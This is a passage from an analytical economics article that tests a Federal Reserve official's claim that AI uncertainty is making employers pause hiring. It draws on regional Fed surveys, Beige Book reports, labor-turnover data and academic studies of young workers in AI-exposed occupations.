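The best defense of Schmid is that a conversation can reveal a change before a survey has a question about it. An executive answering the bank's survey could tick "uncertain/still evaluating impacts" but could not explain what the company was evaluating or whether it had delayed a hire. The January question also covered the whole previous year, so a company that began to hesitate in December might reasonably have reported no change. The bank also hears from executives at events such as its *Kansas City Economic Outlook Conference 2026*, where they and economists share data for business planning.

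Schmid may also have been talking to different businesses from those in the survey. The other industry in which he had heard about the pause was finance, which the Kansas City Fed does not name among the industries in its services survey, although its list ends with "other services firms". About 70 percent of the January responses came from consumer services, such as shops, restaurants and tourism. As a former banker, Schmid presumably speaks to many people in finance. A pause at banks and insurers could be common knowledge among them and barely affect the survey.

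This defense is weaker for manufacturing, where the bank received 113 responses and only about seven companies said they were still evaluating. The timing also weakens it. In November 2025, two months before the bank asked its question about structural change, Schmid said he was hearing about the pause almost continually. If so many employers were already talking about it, one might expect more of them to have chosen the answer about uncertainty, even if the wording did not quite fit.

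The pause is also missing from the Beige Book, which draws on what contacts tell the bank in their own words, so fixed questions cannot explain its absence there. In the reports of March, April, June, July, September and November 2026, the bank's staff described AI as a way to ease labor shortages, a strength of foreign competitors, an obstacle for jobseekers and a skill that applicants lacked, but never as a reason to delay hiring.

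## What do businesses elsewhere in the United States report?

Businesses elsewhere in the country have linked AI to slower hiring somewhat more often than those in Schmid's district, but only a minority have done so. In the New York region, about 15 percent of the service companies that used AI said in August 2026 that they had hired fewer people because of it. In October, the national summary of the Beige Book described businesses in five of the twelve Federal Reserve districts that had reduced staff, delayed hiring or expected to create fewer jobs after investing in AI. Most of these businesses seem to have learned that they can manage with fewer people, whereas Schmid was talking about employers who hold back because they do not yet know whether they can. The reports closest to his come from large institutions in New York and from executives speaking to other Fed officials.

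### The New York Fed's survey

Every August since 2024, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked companies in New York and northern New Jersey about AI. It published the latest results on 1 September 2026 in *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs*, on its research blog, Liberty Street Economics. The bank counted a company as an AI user if it had used AI in its business processes in the previous six months for more than searching for information. By that definition, 61 percent of service companies used AI, up from 40 percent a year earlier, and 51 percent of manufacturers did, up from 26 percent. The bank then asked the AI users how they had changed their workforces because of AI.

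| Change made because of AI | Service companies that use AI | Manufacturers that use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained workers | just over a third | more than 20% |
| Hired fewer workers than they otherwise would have | about 15% | a handful of companies |
| Hired more workers | about 13% | none |
| Laid off workers | 4% | none |

The answers about hiring fewer workers are the most useful for judging Schmid's claim because they compare a company's hiring with what it would have been without AI. They can therefore include jobs that the company never advertised.

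Among service companies using AI, the share that said they were hiring less because of it rose slightly, from 12 percent a year earlier to 15 percent in 2026. But the share of service companies using AI grew from 40 to 61 percent, so those hiring less because of AI rose from about 5 percent of all service companies in the survey to about 9 percent. The share of all service companies hiring more because of AI grew about as fast, from roughly 5 to 8 percent.

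Because these are shares of companies, the two groups' effects on the number of jobs may not cancel out. One insurer that decides against hiring 200 claims clerks would outweigh a dozen companies that each hire an AI specialist. The jobs also differ, so the AI positions would do little to help people looking for work as clerks.

Even 9 percent is higher than the closest figure in the Kansas City Fed's January survey, which was probably no more than 4 percent of service companies. The gap may come partly from the seven months between the surveys and partly from differences in their questions. The Kansas City answers add up to about 100 percent, so each company could apparently give only one, even if it wanted both fewer people and different skills. New York also has many large employers in finance, information and business services, the industries where the New York Fed found the most AI use.

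Schmid had heard about a pause in finance and manufacturing. The New York results are compatible with a pause in finance, although the bank did not publish hiring figures for that industry. They offer almost no support for a pause in manufacturing, where about half the companies used AI and only a few were hiring less because of it.

### What the survey could miss

The New York Fed's question doesn't distinguish companies that have decided they don't need more workers from those still waiting to find out, since both would report that they "hired fewer workers." It could also miss a short pause. A company that delayed a hire from March to June would have no reason to report in August that it had hired fewer people over the past six months.

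A more serious limitation is that the bank put these questions only to companies that already used AI. Employers that leave jobs empty because they do not yet understand what AI can do may well be non-users. In August 2026, 39 percent of service companies were non-users. About half of them said that AI did not suit their type of work, so they had little reason to delay hiring over it. The other half, roughly a fifth of all service companies, might have been undecided about AI. About a quarter of non-users thought AI was not yet good enough to benefit them, and roughly a third said they lacked staff with the technical skills to use it well. Employers in this last group might hire someone with those skills, or they might do what Schmid described and first work out which skills they need.

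The retraining results are modest evidence against a widespread pause in hiring. Most companies that retrained people were helping them do their current jobs better rather than preparing them for new ones. They taught staff to use chatbots, automate repetitive tasks and check what AI tools produce. One had introduced AI to process payments, with a person overseeing it. These employers appear to know what the jobs are and to expect them to continue, at least for now. If AI had made jobs so uncertain that employers could not describe their next hire, more of them would probably be training people for different roles.

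AI use was also light. Three-quarters of service companies described their investment in AI as minimal to modest. At the typical service company using AI, only 17 percent of workers used it, and at the typical manufacturer, 7 percent did. Such light use makes it less likely that AI had already replaced much labor. But it is what one would expect if companies were still experimenting, so it fits Schmid's account better than the retraining results do.

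### What companies expected, and what they did

In August 2025, companies expected AI to affect hiring more than it had so far. Of the service companies that planned to use AI over the next six months, nearly a quarter expected to hire fewer workers because of it, Campus Technology (2025) reported. PYMNTS's *NY Fed Sees Little Job Fallout From AI* put the figure at 23 percent and added that 13 percent planned to cut jobs. Manufacturers planned no job cuts. A year later, 15 percent of service companies using AI said they had hired fewer workers, and 4 percent said they had laid people off.

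This comparison is not quite a test of the forecasts, because the plans covered the six months up to February 2026 and the later answers covered the six months after that. The companies that planned to use AI in 2025 were also not necessarily the same as those using it in 2026. But about the same share of companies had expected layoffs in the 2024 survey, and the New York Fed noted that very few had gone through with them, according to HR Dive.

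Reported layoffs have been erratic. In the 2024 survey, 10 percent of service companies using AI said they had laid off workers because of it. The figure fell to 1 percent in 2025, as Liberty Street Economics reported at the time, and then rose to 4 percent. Only a quarter of service companies used AI in 2024, so a few unusual answers could have had a large effect that year. The rise since 2025 is too small to establish a trend.

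Expectations can cause a pause in hiring even if they later prove wrong, and Yongseok Shin thought they were already slowing hiring. The 23 percent who expected to hire less may therefore matter as much to Schmid's claim as the smaller share who later said they had. However, if expectations alone had caused a large pause, more than 15 percent of AI users should have reported hiring less by August 2026, unless most of the employers who were waiting did not use AI.

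A Dallas Fed survey gives similar figures for another part of the country. Ten percent of business executives said AI had decreased their need for workers, according to the 2025 comments quoted by Campus Technology. The reduction in hiring was concentrated in jobs that require a college degree. Companies have more reason to delay hiring for such jobs, which usually cost more to fill. But many of these jobs involve writing, analysis or programming, which AI can do, so the same pattern would also appear if companies needed fewer graduates.

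Small businesses need separate attention because one hire can be a large share of their staff. *AI Adoption and Employment Expectations* (Aarons and Sarkar, 2026), a New York Fed analysis published in October, uses data from the 2025 edition of the Fed's Small Business Credit Survey on how AI users expected their employment and revenue to change over the next 12 months. Having both measures helps, since weak sales would not explain why an owner who expects revenue to grow does not expect to add staff. Still, a gap between the plans of AI users and non-users would not measure the effect of AI, because a business that is already growing may be more likely to try new software.

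### What Waller and Paulson heard

Other Fed officials, like Schmid, had been hearing from companies that were unsure how AI would affect their staffing. On 23 February 2026, less than two weeks before Schmid's remark, Christopher Waller said that companies were still trying to determine whether AI would reduce their need for workers or let them move existing workers to other tasks, according to headlines collected by Metals Mine (2026). He thought AI was one reason hiring might stay weak.

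Waller also said that companies were starting to shed workers after hiring too many, which would hold down hiring even at companies with no interest in AI. He was arguing more broadly that demand for labor was weakening.

Anna Paulson, the president of the Philadelphia Fed and a voting member of the FOMC in 2026, gave a more mixed account on 19 May in *Navigating Uncertainty*, a speech at an Atlanta Fed conference (Paulson 2026). She said some of her contacts described growing pressure in boardrooms to use AI's efficiencies to cut costs, including through layoffs. Others disagreed, and many expected AI "to slow hiring rather than trigger job cuts".

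Paulson's contacts were making a forecast, whereas Schmid described what businesses were already doing. Slower hiring also doesn't necessarily mean a pause, since some of these companies may have expected to need fewer people.

Some of the businesses Paulson heard from were clearly waiting, but for a different reason. She said uncertainty was "taking a toll", particularly uncertainty about the conflict in the Middle East, and that companies had put some projects on hold until they knew more. Businesses that postpone a project often postpone the hiring for it too. An executive could easily mention both the postponed project and AI in the same conversation, and a Fed president would then have to guess which was the reason for the delay in hiring.

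Asked later about AI's effect on inflation, Paulson said she often spoke to someone "super enthusiastic" about AI and then to someone "super gloomy", and did not know how to combine the two accounts. She said it would help to see the stories appear in the data.

Mary Daly had also described employers waiting on AI, so at least four Fed officials reported something similar within about four months. They talk to different businesses, so Schmid is unlikely to have merely misunderstood a few people in Kansas City. But their reports are not fully independent, because executives in Philadelphia and Denver read the same news about AI, and large companies hire the same consultants. Companies that share the problem of weak hiring may also have picked up the same explanation for it.

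### Five districts in October

The Beige Book had linked AI to employment before Schmid's remark. *Beige Book Sees US Growth Muted Amid Stable Labor* (Ryser) reports that employers in most districts said in October 2025 that they were reducing their headcounts, citing weaker demand, economic uncertainty and "in some cases" investment in AI. *Latest Beige Book Findings Show Continue 2025 Growth* (Boulard, 2025) reports that, in the next edition, some companies said AI had replaced entry-level jobs or had made existing workers productive enough to limit new hiring.

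A year later, the national summary of 14 October 2026 reported that AI had made some businesses in five districts more productive, according to *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026). Those businesses had responded by not replacing people who left, putting off hiring or lowering their expectations of future job growth. The article's headline is stronger than this finding, because a business counted even if it had only postponed a hire or expected to add fewer jobs, and a few businesses could be enough to put a district among the five. Ehsan noted that the summary did not name the districts, and that most of the twelve reported little or no change in overall employment.

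These cases differed across districts. *美联储褐皮书* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (Cailian Press), reported that some large institutions in New York had begun cutting particular jobs or holding off on hiring while they built AI into their operations, and that demand for marketing staff had weakened. In Chicago, one business services company said that AI had made it productive enough not to replace some workers who left. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Beige Book Report* (2026), recruiters for information technology jobs said that AI was not causing layoffs but was "dampening the creation of new jobs". Minneapolis would fit the summary's description, although it may not be one of the five.

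Of these, only the New York institutions resemble Schmid's businesses. They were holding off on hiring while they introduced AI, before they could know exactly how the work would be divided. The Chicago company had already learned that it could manage with fewer people. The summary puts productivity gains before delayed hiring, which suggests that most of the other cases were more like Chicago. Such a company may delay hiring to save money because its existing staff can handle more work. It will probably hire again when sales grow, rather than when it understands AI better.

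AI did not dominate hiring in October either. Cailian Press counted eight districts where employment grew slightly or modestly and four where it hardly changed. AI was adding to demand for some workers, since data center developers were struggling to find enough qualified electricians and technicians. In the Minneapolis district, a new paid-leave law led Minnesota companies to hire more people to cover for absent staff, and a staffing company with offices across the district had strong orders. A contact in Wisconsin said hiring had slowed but there were still "plenty of opportunities out there".

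The edition of 25 November described a slightly stronger labor market. According to economyxAI Sector Watch's *November 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary, eight districts added jobs and four held steady, but most hiring replaced people who had left and many companies were hesitant. That hesitation could be the kind Schmid meant, but employers had other reasons to be cautious. Consumer spending was flat, construction was declining, banks in several districts had tightened credit and businesses expected their costs to keep rising. Companies that replace people who leave also have not paused hiring for those jobs, even if they are reluctant to create new ones.

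### Why the accounts differ

The New York Fed concluded that AI was changing work more than it was cutting jobs, while several officials heard that AI was holding back hiring. Both can be right, because a company can delay hiring without cutting anyone. For example, an employer with 40 workers that leaves one new job unfilled can truthfully report no layoffs and no change in staff, while its chief executive tells a Fed president that the company is pausing hiring because of AI.

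The size of the companies could explain a larger part of the difference. Surveys that report shares of companies usually give a small company's answer as much weight as a large one's. Suppose a survey covers 95 companies with 20 employees each and 5 with 5,000 each. If only the 5 large ones pause hiring, the survey will show a pause at 5 percent of companies, but those companies employ 93 percent of the workers. Fed presidents and governors probably hear disproportionately from large employers, and the New York institutions that were holding off on hiring were large. A pause at large companies could therefore matter a good deal for the economy even if surveys show only a small share of companies pausing.

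Executives may also blame AI for a slowdown that has another cause. A company with disappointing sales looks better managed if it says it needs no new staff because of AI. The boardroom pressure that Paulson described adds to this temptation, because directors who want savings from AI will be pleased to hear about them. In the October 2025 Beige Book, employers cited weak demand and uncertainty as well as AI, and a company affected by all three can choose which to mention. Businesses have less reason to do this in the Kansas City survey, because the bank does not publish their names with their answers. But employers can also understate AI's role, because a manager who is quietly replacing people with software may not want to say so.

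In its survey of 29 October to 5 November 2026, the Cleveland Fed repeated a set of questions about hiring from a year earlier and added one asking companies to describe the impact of AI on their employment and hiring, according to Isler (2026), in *SORCE Insights*. To identify a pause, researchers would also have to ask whether a company had postponed filling a particular job, what it was waiting to learn and when it expected to decide. They would have to ask companies that do not use AI the same questions, then check six months later whether each company had hired anyone.

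## Do employment data show that AI is reducing hiring?

Employers have become slower to hire people in their early twenties for jobs that AI can do, and AI is probably part of the reason. But AI cannot explain most of the weak hiring across the economy, which began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought AI into wide use. The data neither confirm nor refute Schmid's claim that AI is leading businesses to pause hiring, because they do not distinguish a delayed hire from a job that no longer exists.

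### Hiring since 2019

Every month, the federal government asks a sample of employers how many people they hired, how many left and how many jobs they were trying to fill. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) gives the latest results, for October 2026. The bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) covers December 2025, the most recent month available when Schmid spoke. The table compares both months with approximate monthly averages for 2019, the last full year before the pandemic.

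| | 2019 | December 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job openings | about 7 million | 6.5 million | 7.7 million |
| Hires | about 5.8 million | 5.3 million | 5.4 million |
| Quits | about 3.5 million | 3.2 million | 3.3 million |
| Layoffs and discharges | about 1.8 million | 1.8 million | 1.6 million |
| Unemployment rate | 3.7% | 4.4% | 4.2% (September) |

The counts understate the slowdown because the economy has more jobs than in 2019. The hires rate fell from about 3.9 percent to 3.4 percent. With nearly 160 million people on payrolls, that is a difference of about 800,000 hires a month.

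Most of this fall came before AI use was widespread. The hires rate reached about 4.5 percent in early 2022, when employers were refilling jobs after the pandemic. It was back to around 4 percent, close to its 2019 level, by the time ChatGPT appeared, and had dropped to roughly its current level by the middle of 2024. In August 2024, only a quarter of the service companies in the New York Fed's survey used AI. That share has since more than doubled, while the hires rate has hardly changed. Employers could have paused hiring because of what they expected AI to do, before they used it themselves, but it is hard to believe that many were already doing so in 2022.

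Since Schmid's remark, hiring has stayed low while other parts of the labor market have improved. Over the year to October 2026, job openings rose by 569,000 and quits by 320,000, while layoffs fell by 324,000. The hires rate was slightly above the initial October 2025 figure of 3.2 percent, reported in *U.S. Job Openings Increased Marginally in October* (2025). Some of that increase would have happened without any new jobs, because employers usually replace at least some workers who quit.

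An employer that is pausing hiring does not advertise jobs, so the rise in openings is not what one would expect during a pause. Openings per hire rose from about 1.2 in December 2025 to 1.4 in October 2026. Employers were advertising more jobs without filling many more, which looks more like a search for people with different skills than a pause. This is consistent with the mismatch that businesses in Schmid's district were reporting by November. Even in finance and insurance, openings rose by 162,000 in October, though a single month's figure for one industry is unreliable, and hires there changed little.

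The monthly jobs reports are less consistent. Hiring in May 2026 far exceeded expectations, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened*, though an early start to summer work may have helped. Employers added just 29,000 jobs in September, according to PBS News' *What a hiring slowdown signals about the state of the U.S. economy* (2026), but unemployment was only 4.2 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Mary Daly had estimated that the economy needed 30,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady, which is almost exactly the September gain.

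### Young workers in exposed jobs

To separate AI's effect on hiring from other causes, most researchers rank occupations by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. They then check whether employment in the most exposed occupations, such as accounting, has fallen behind employment in less exposed ones, such as roofing, since AI tools spread. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general fall in spending, doesn't change the gap between them.

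The best-known study of this kind is Stanford University's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The first version came out in August 2025 and a revised one a year later.

They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three-fifths, employment in that age group grew by about 10 percent. If the exposed group had grown at the same rate, it would have had 110 workers for every 100 in 2022. It had 89, which is 19 percent fewer, and this gap is the headline figure. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs rather than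 losses in the exposed ones.

Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose about 6 percent over the period, and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no sign of widespread job losses.

The missing junior jobs are also too few to explain much of the national slowdown. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. The gap therefore amounts to at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample, built up over 43 months, or less than 0.03 percent of employment a month. The national hires rate has fallen by half a percentage point since 2019. Young workers change jobs often, so each missing job means more than one missing hire, but even doubling the monthly figure to allow for this would explain only about a tenth of the national fall.

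Brynjolfsson and colleagues then checked whether the group of young workers in exposed jobs had shrunk because more were leaving or because fewer were being hired. Their departure rate fell at least as much as that of young workers in less exposed jobs, which suggests that companies were not replacing their existing junior staff with AI. But after 2022, hiring of young workers into exposed jobs fell behind hiring into less exposed ones. This agrees with Schmid's claim that businesses are holding back from hiring rather than laying people off. However, a study of California that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found signs of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers.

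Brynjolfsson and colleagues also distinguished between AI use that replaces a worker's labor and use that makes the worker more productive, based on records of how people in different occupations use Claude, Anthropic's AI system. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly gave whole tasks to the AI. It did not fall in occupations where people mostly worked alongside the AI, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly there.

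### Interest rates, technology firms and degrees

The decline may have started too early for AI to be its main cause. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports that two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, argue that employment in exposed occupations turned down months before ChatGPT came out. They blame the Federal Reserve, which raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. Companies that cut back usually stop hiring first, which hurts people who don't yet have a job. Unemployment among those aged 20 to 24 rose from 5.5 percent in the spring of 2023 to 8.2 percent in December 2025. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing is hard to explain if AI caused the decline.

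In the Stanford data, exposed jobs were already losing ground before ChatGPT. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth up to mid-2020, when office work held up better than in-person work. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had roughly cancelled the pandemic gain by November 2022. Only the remaining 17 points, which came later, could plausibly be due to AI. That later fall is hard to explain by interest rates alone, because it continued after rates had peaked and started to come down.

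Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested this explanation by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI hardly changed. But their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected law firms or software companies.

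Over-hiring by technology firms is a weaker explanation. Many of them expanded fast during the pandemic and then cut back, and they employ a lot of young people in exposed jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found essentially the same result when they left out all computer occupations, and only a slightly smaller one when they left out technology firms.

Education made much more difference. Exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, and graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to 9, which was barely statistically significant. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, which was no longer significant.

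AI may be best at the kind of formal knowledge that people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Alternatively, graduates may be struggling for some other reason, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, and the jobs they wanted just happen to have high exposure scores. This second explanation cannot be complete, because a similar gap appears in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees.

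Errors in measuring exposure could also mislead. Random mistakes in ranking occupations would mix exposed jobs with unexposed ones and make a real gap look smaller. A systematic mistake is worse, because if a score actually measures office work, any problem affecting office workers would look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures of exposure and got similar results, with employment of young workers down by 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But if all the measures rank office work highly, they could all be wrong in the same way.

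The size of the gap is the least certain part of the study. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the revised study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) attribute the discrepancy mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revisions to the survey's population weights. They also note that Census Bureau research using government administrative records found a broadly similar pattern by age and industry. That makes the direction of the result more believable than the 19 percent figure.

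### Companies that adopted AI

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger compared companies that had adopted AI with companies that had not, using résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American companies. They counted a company as an adopter if it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. In the year and a half from early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell by a little under a tenth relative to other companies, while senior employment kept rising. As in the Stanford study, most of the fall came from slower hiring rather than departures.

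Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared junior with senior staff at the same companies, which let them rule out anything that affected a whole company equally, such as expensive loans. They could not fully rule out that adopters had hired too many juniors in 2021. But the largest declines were in wholesale and retail trade, so technology firms correcting their own over-hiring cannot be the main cause. The study counts a company as an adopter only if it advertised for a specialist, so a company that never did is a non-adopter even if its staff use ChatGPT all day. Such misclassification would probably make the effect look smaller.

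Similarly, Raymond and Dillon found that large companies posted fewer technical jobs after adopting GitHub Copilot. But the companies in both studies chose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have been planning to reorganize their staff anyway.

This approach is particularly bad at detecting the pause that Schmid described. In January 2026, an information technology company in the Boston Fed's district said that it had "paused hiring plans as it considered using AI instead", as Axios reported from the Beige Book. That company had not adopted AI, at least for the work in question, so a researcher would probably place it in the comparison group. If many companies did the same, hiring would fall in both groups and the difference between them would understate the effect of AI. Comparing occupations avoids this problem because it captures the drop in hiring whether or not the employer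 uses AI, but it would not detect a pause that affected every occupation equally.

### How long people take to find work

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), by researchers at two Federal Reserve banks, uses data on people searching for jobs instead of payrolls. The Cleveland Fed published it in November. Since late 2022, the researchers found, unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among young workers. Workers in those occupations were not losing or leaving their jobs any faster, but were taking longer to find new ones, which supports the Stanford finding about hiring.

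Some of young graduates' trouble finding work is much older than AI. They used to find jobs faster than people with only a high school education. Business Journal Daily's *Job advantage for college grads shrinks, economic adviser says* reports that this advantage has been shrinking since about 2000, according to Kaymak's earlier research. Part of the recent gap could therefore be a continuation of that decline.

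The Richmond Fed paper *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) groups people by how steadily they usually work. For people who are almost always employed, the chance of finding a job when unemployed fell by 13 percentage points between November 2022 and September 2025. For those who are strongly attached to work but lose their jobs more often, it fell by only 2 points. The declines were 19 and 10 points in the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, so the recent fall was unusually concentrated in the first group. The decline was also largest in occupations highly exposed to AI. The low point came in September 2025, before Schmid began talking about AI and hiring, so the people he heard from may have been describing a slowdown that had already stopped getting worse.

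In *Aggregate or Structural*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) then estimated how much each group contributed to the overall decline, from July 2023 to March 2026, in the rate at which people leave unemployment. They attribute about half of the decline to people in less exposed occupations and at most about a third to steady workers in highly exposed occupations. They conclude that AI is "an important but not dominant factor".

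Even a third is probably too high an estimate of AI's effect. If weak demand made it harder for builders and care workers to find jobs, it presumably did the same to programmers, so only the extra decline among exposed workers might be due to AI. The link to AI also rests partly on the absence of such a gap in the past, except in the early 2000s, which Borovičková and Macaluso connect with the spread of personal computers. But the dot-com boom also collapsed then and many technology workers lost their jobs, so a slump in one industry might produce the same pattern.

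They found that job-finding fell only modestly among people new to the labor market, which seems to conflict with the Stanford results. Both findings can be true if graduates who fail to get a job in programming or finance take one in a shop or a restaurant. Employment in exposed occupations then falls, but the graduates do not stay unemployed.

### Studies that found little or no effect

This may also help explain the results for the class of 2026. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. They chose the summer because unemployment among recent graduates is especially high then, and 2026 because it might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers,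 and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had given up looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate hiring. It is weaker evidence against slower hiring in particular occupations, because a law graduate working in a café counts as employed. A small monthly sample of recent graduates can also miss a moderate change. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work. Remote work is another possible reason for employers to avoid beginners, because they are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for remote work made little difference, but other researchers using online résumés found that remote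 work explained much of the apparent effect of AI.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, has tracked whether the mix of occupations is changing faster than it did when computers and the internet spread. In October 2025, its researchers reported that the change was only slightly faster and had begun before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite this work as agreeing with their finding that jobs exposed to AI have not declined across the board. However, the mix of occupations is a poor test for a hiring pause. When few people are hired and few leave, most workers stay in their occupations, so a pause would tend to keep the mix the same.

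On 10 March 2026, four days after Schmid's remark, Jed Kolko of the Peterson Institute for International Economics presented his analysis of the research at an event described in The Hamilton Project's *AI + work* (2026). Bharat Chandar from the Stanford team and Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, then joined a panel that focused on which data sources are most useful for detecting an effect of AI. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of data, since the gap for young workers is six times as large in the ADP payroll sample as in the American Community Survey.

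Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said in a speech on 28 September 2026 that there was limited evidence of AI causing widespread disruption in the labor market (Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*). The next day, Fed governor Michael Barr said that AI had not yet had a material effect on the labor market but that governments and businesses should prepare for one (Campbell, 2026, *Barr*).

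Cook had sounded more alarmed in February. She spoke then of "the most significant reorganization of work in generations" and cited changes in coding jobs and the difficulty of finding entry-level work as evidence that it had begun, according to The Standard's *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees possible short-term unemployment rise*. The two speeches are compatible because new programmers can struggle without widespread disruption, which is what the Stanford study found.

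### Delayed or gone for good?

If AI is making employers hire fewer juniors, they could be waiting to see what it can do, or they could already be using it for the work that juniors did. The strongest evidence that they are already using it this way is that the decline is largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. A pause ought to affect occupations where people work alongside AI too, because those employers also have to decide what skills the next person should have. The gap has also widened steadily since 2022, which suggests a lasting change, although employers might extend a pause each time a better model came out.

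The age pattern fits either explanation. New graduates produce less while they are learning, whereas experienced hires are useful almost at once, so an employer loses less output by delaying the hiring of graduates. A business that was unsure about AI might therefore put off hiring beginners first, even if it expected to need them later.

Employment among workers in their late twenties offers limited evidence on whether people who miss a first job catch up later. Most people who were between 26 and 30 in June 2026 had been between 22 and 26 when ChatGPT came out, so they were starting their careers as junior hiring slowed. If those who missed a first job had never caught up, employment in exposed occupations should by now be lagging badly in this age group too. In the Stanford sample that goes back to 2018, the gap for this group was about 5 percentage points and not statistically significant,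 compared with 18 points for people aged 22 to 25. Some may have found jobs later, which would be encouraging for those now waiting. But hiring had slowed less when they were looking, so many may never have missed a first job.

The next few years of payroll data should help distinguish a pause in hiring from a lasting loss of jobs. If employers have only been pausing, the gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs should shrink as hiring resumes, but if AI has taken over the work, the gap should remain even when sales are growing and interest rates are falling. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time rather than fixed age groups, because an employer that resumed hiring in 2027 might choose a 26-year-old who wasn't hired in 2024.

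Actual hires will be a better guide than job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research showing that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they are less intent on filling, so the recent rise in openings may overstate how many people employers want to hire. It would be even better to follow the companies that cut junior hiring in 2023 and see what they do after several years of using AI, when uncertainty about today's tools should no longer be holding back their hiring.

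## What besides AI could explain weak hiring?

Lower immigration and an aging population explain much of why the United States now adds so few jobs each month, but much less of why employers hire so few people, because most hiring replaces workers who leave. Employers also wanted fewer workers in 2025, and AI is only one possible reason. Slow sales outside health care, uncertainty about tariffs and earlier over-hiring probably all contributed. The conflict with Iran began too late to have caused the slowdown in hiring.

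### What Schmid said about aging

In a speech in Denver on 3 March 2026, three days before his remark about AI, Schmid said the aging of the population was a "structural transformation" of the economy as important as AI, though it attracted less attention. According to the Kansas City Fed's text of the speech, the economy added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, the slowest growth on record outside a recession. The population grew by half a percent, the slowest on record outside wars and pandemics. With immigration down steeply and more people retiring, far fewer new workers were looking for jobs.

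Schmid said that projections showed the American workforce starting to shrink around the middle of the century, but the San Francisco Fed's *Monetary Policy in a Slow (to No) Growth Labor Market* puts the decline within the coming decade unless immigration rises.

Schmid said that these changes had "balanced" much of the weak hiring by reducing the number of people who needed jobs. He did not quite say that they had caused it, which leaves open why employers were hiring so slowly.

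### Do 400,000 people leave the labor market each month?

The Albuquerque Journal gave no source for Schmid's February estimate that the labor market was losing 400,000 workers a month to retirements and immigration policy. Official data rule out a net loss near that size, which would shrink the labor force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) by 4.8 million people a year, or nearly 3 percent.

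In *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Seth Murray and Ivan Vidangos estimate how large the labor force would be in normal economic conditions. They found that it grew by 0.75 percent, or about 1.3 million people, in 2025, and expected it to grow by 0.04 percent, or fewer than 100,000 people, in 2026. By their estimates, the labor force had almost stopped growing but was not shrinking by 400,000 people a month.

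Schmid's number makes more sense if it counts only people leaving the labor force. The 4 million baby boomers who he said were leaving work each year would account for about 330,000 of them a month. If the labor force still grew by 1.3 million in 2025, more than 5 million people must have joined it.

Net immigration, the number of people who arrive minus the number who leave, fell from 2.3 million in 2024 to around 400,000 in 2025, according to Fed governor Christopher Waller's speech *One Transitory Shock After Another* (2026). This drop of 1.9 million mostly represents people who never came and so cannot have left the labor market, even though it is close to the top of Schmid's November estimate of 1 to 2 million. For unauthorized immigrants alone, however, Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou estimate that 548,000 more left than arrived in 2025, in the Dallas Fed analysis *Break-even employment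 declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*.

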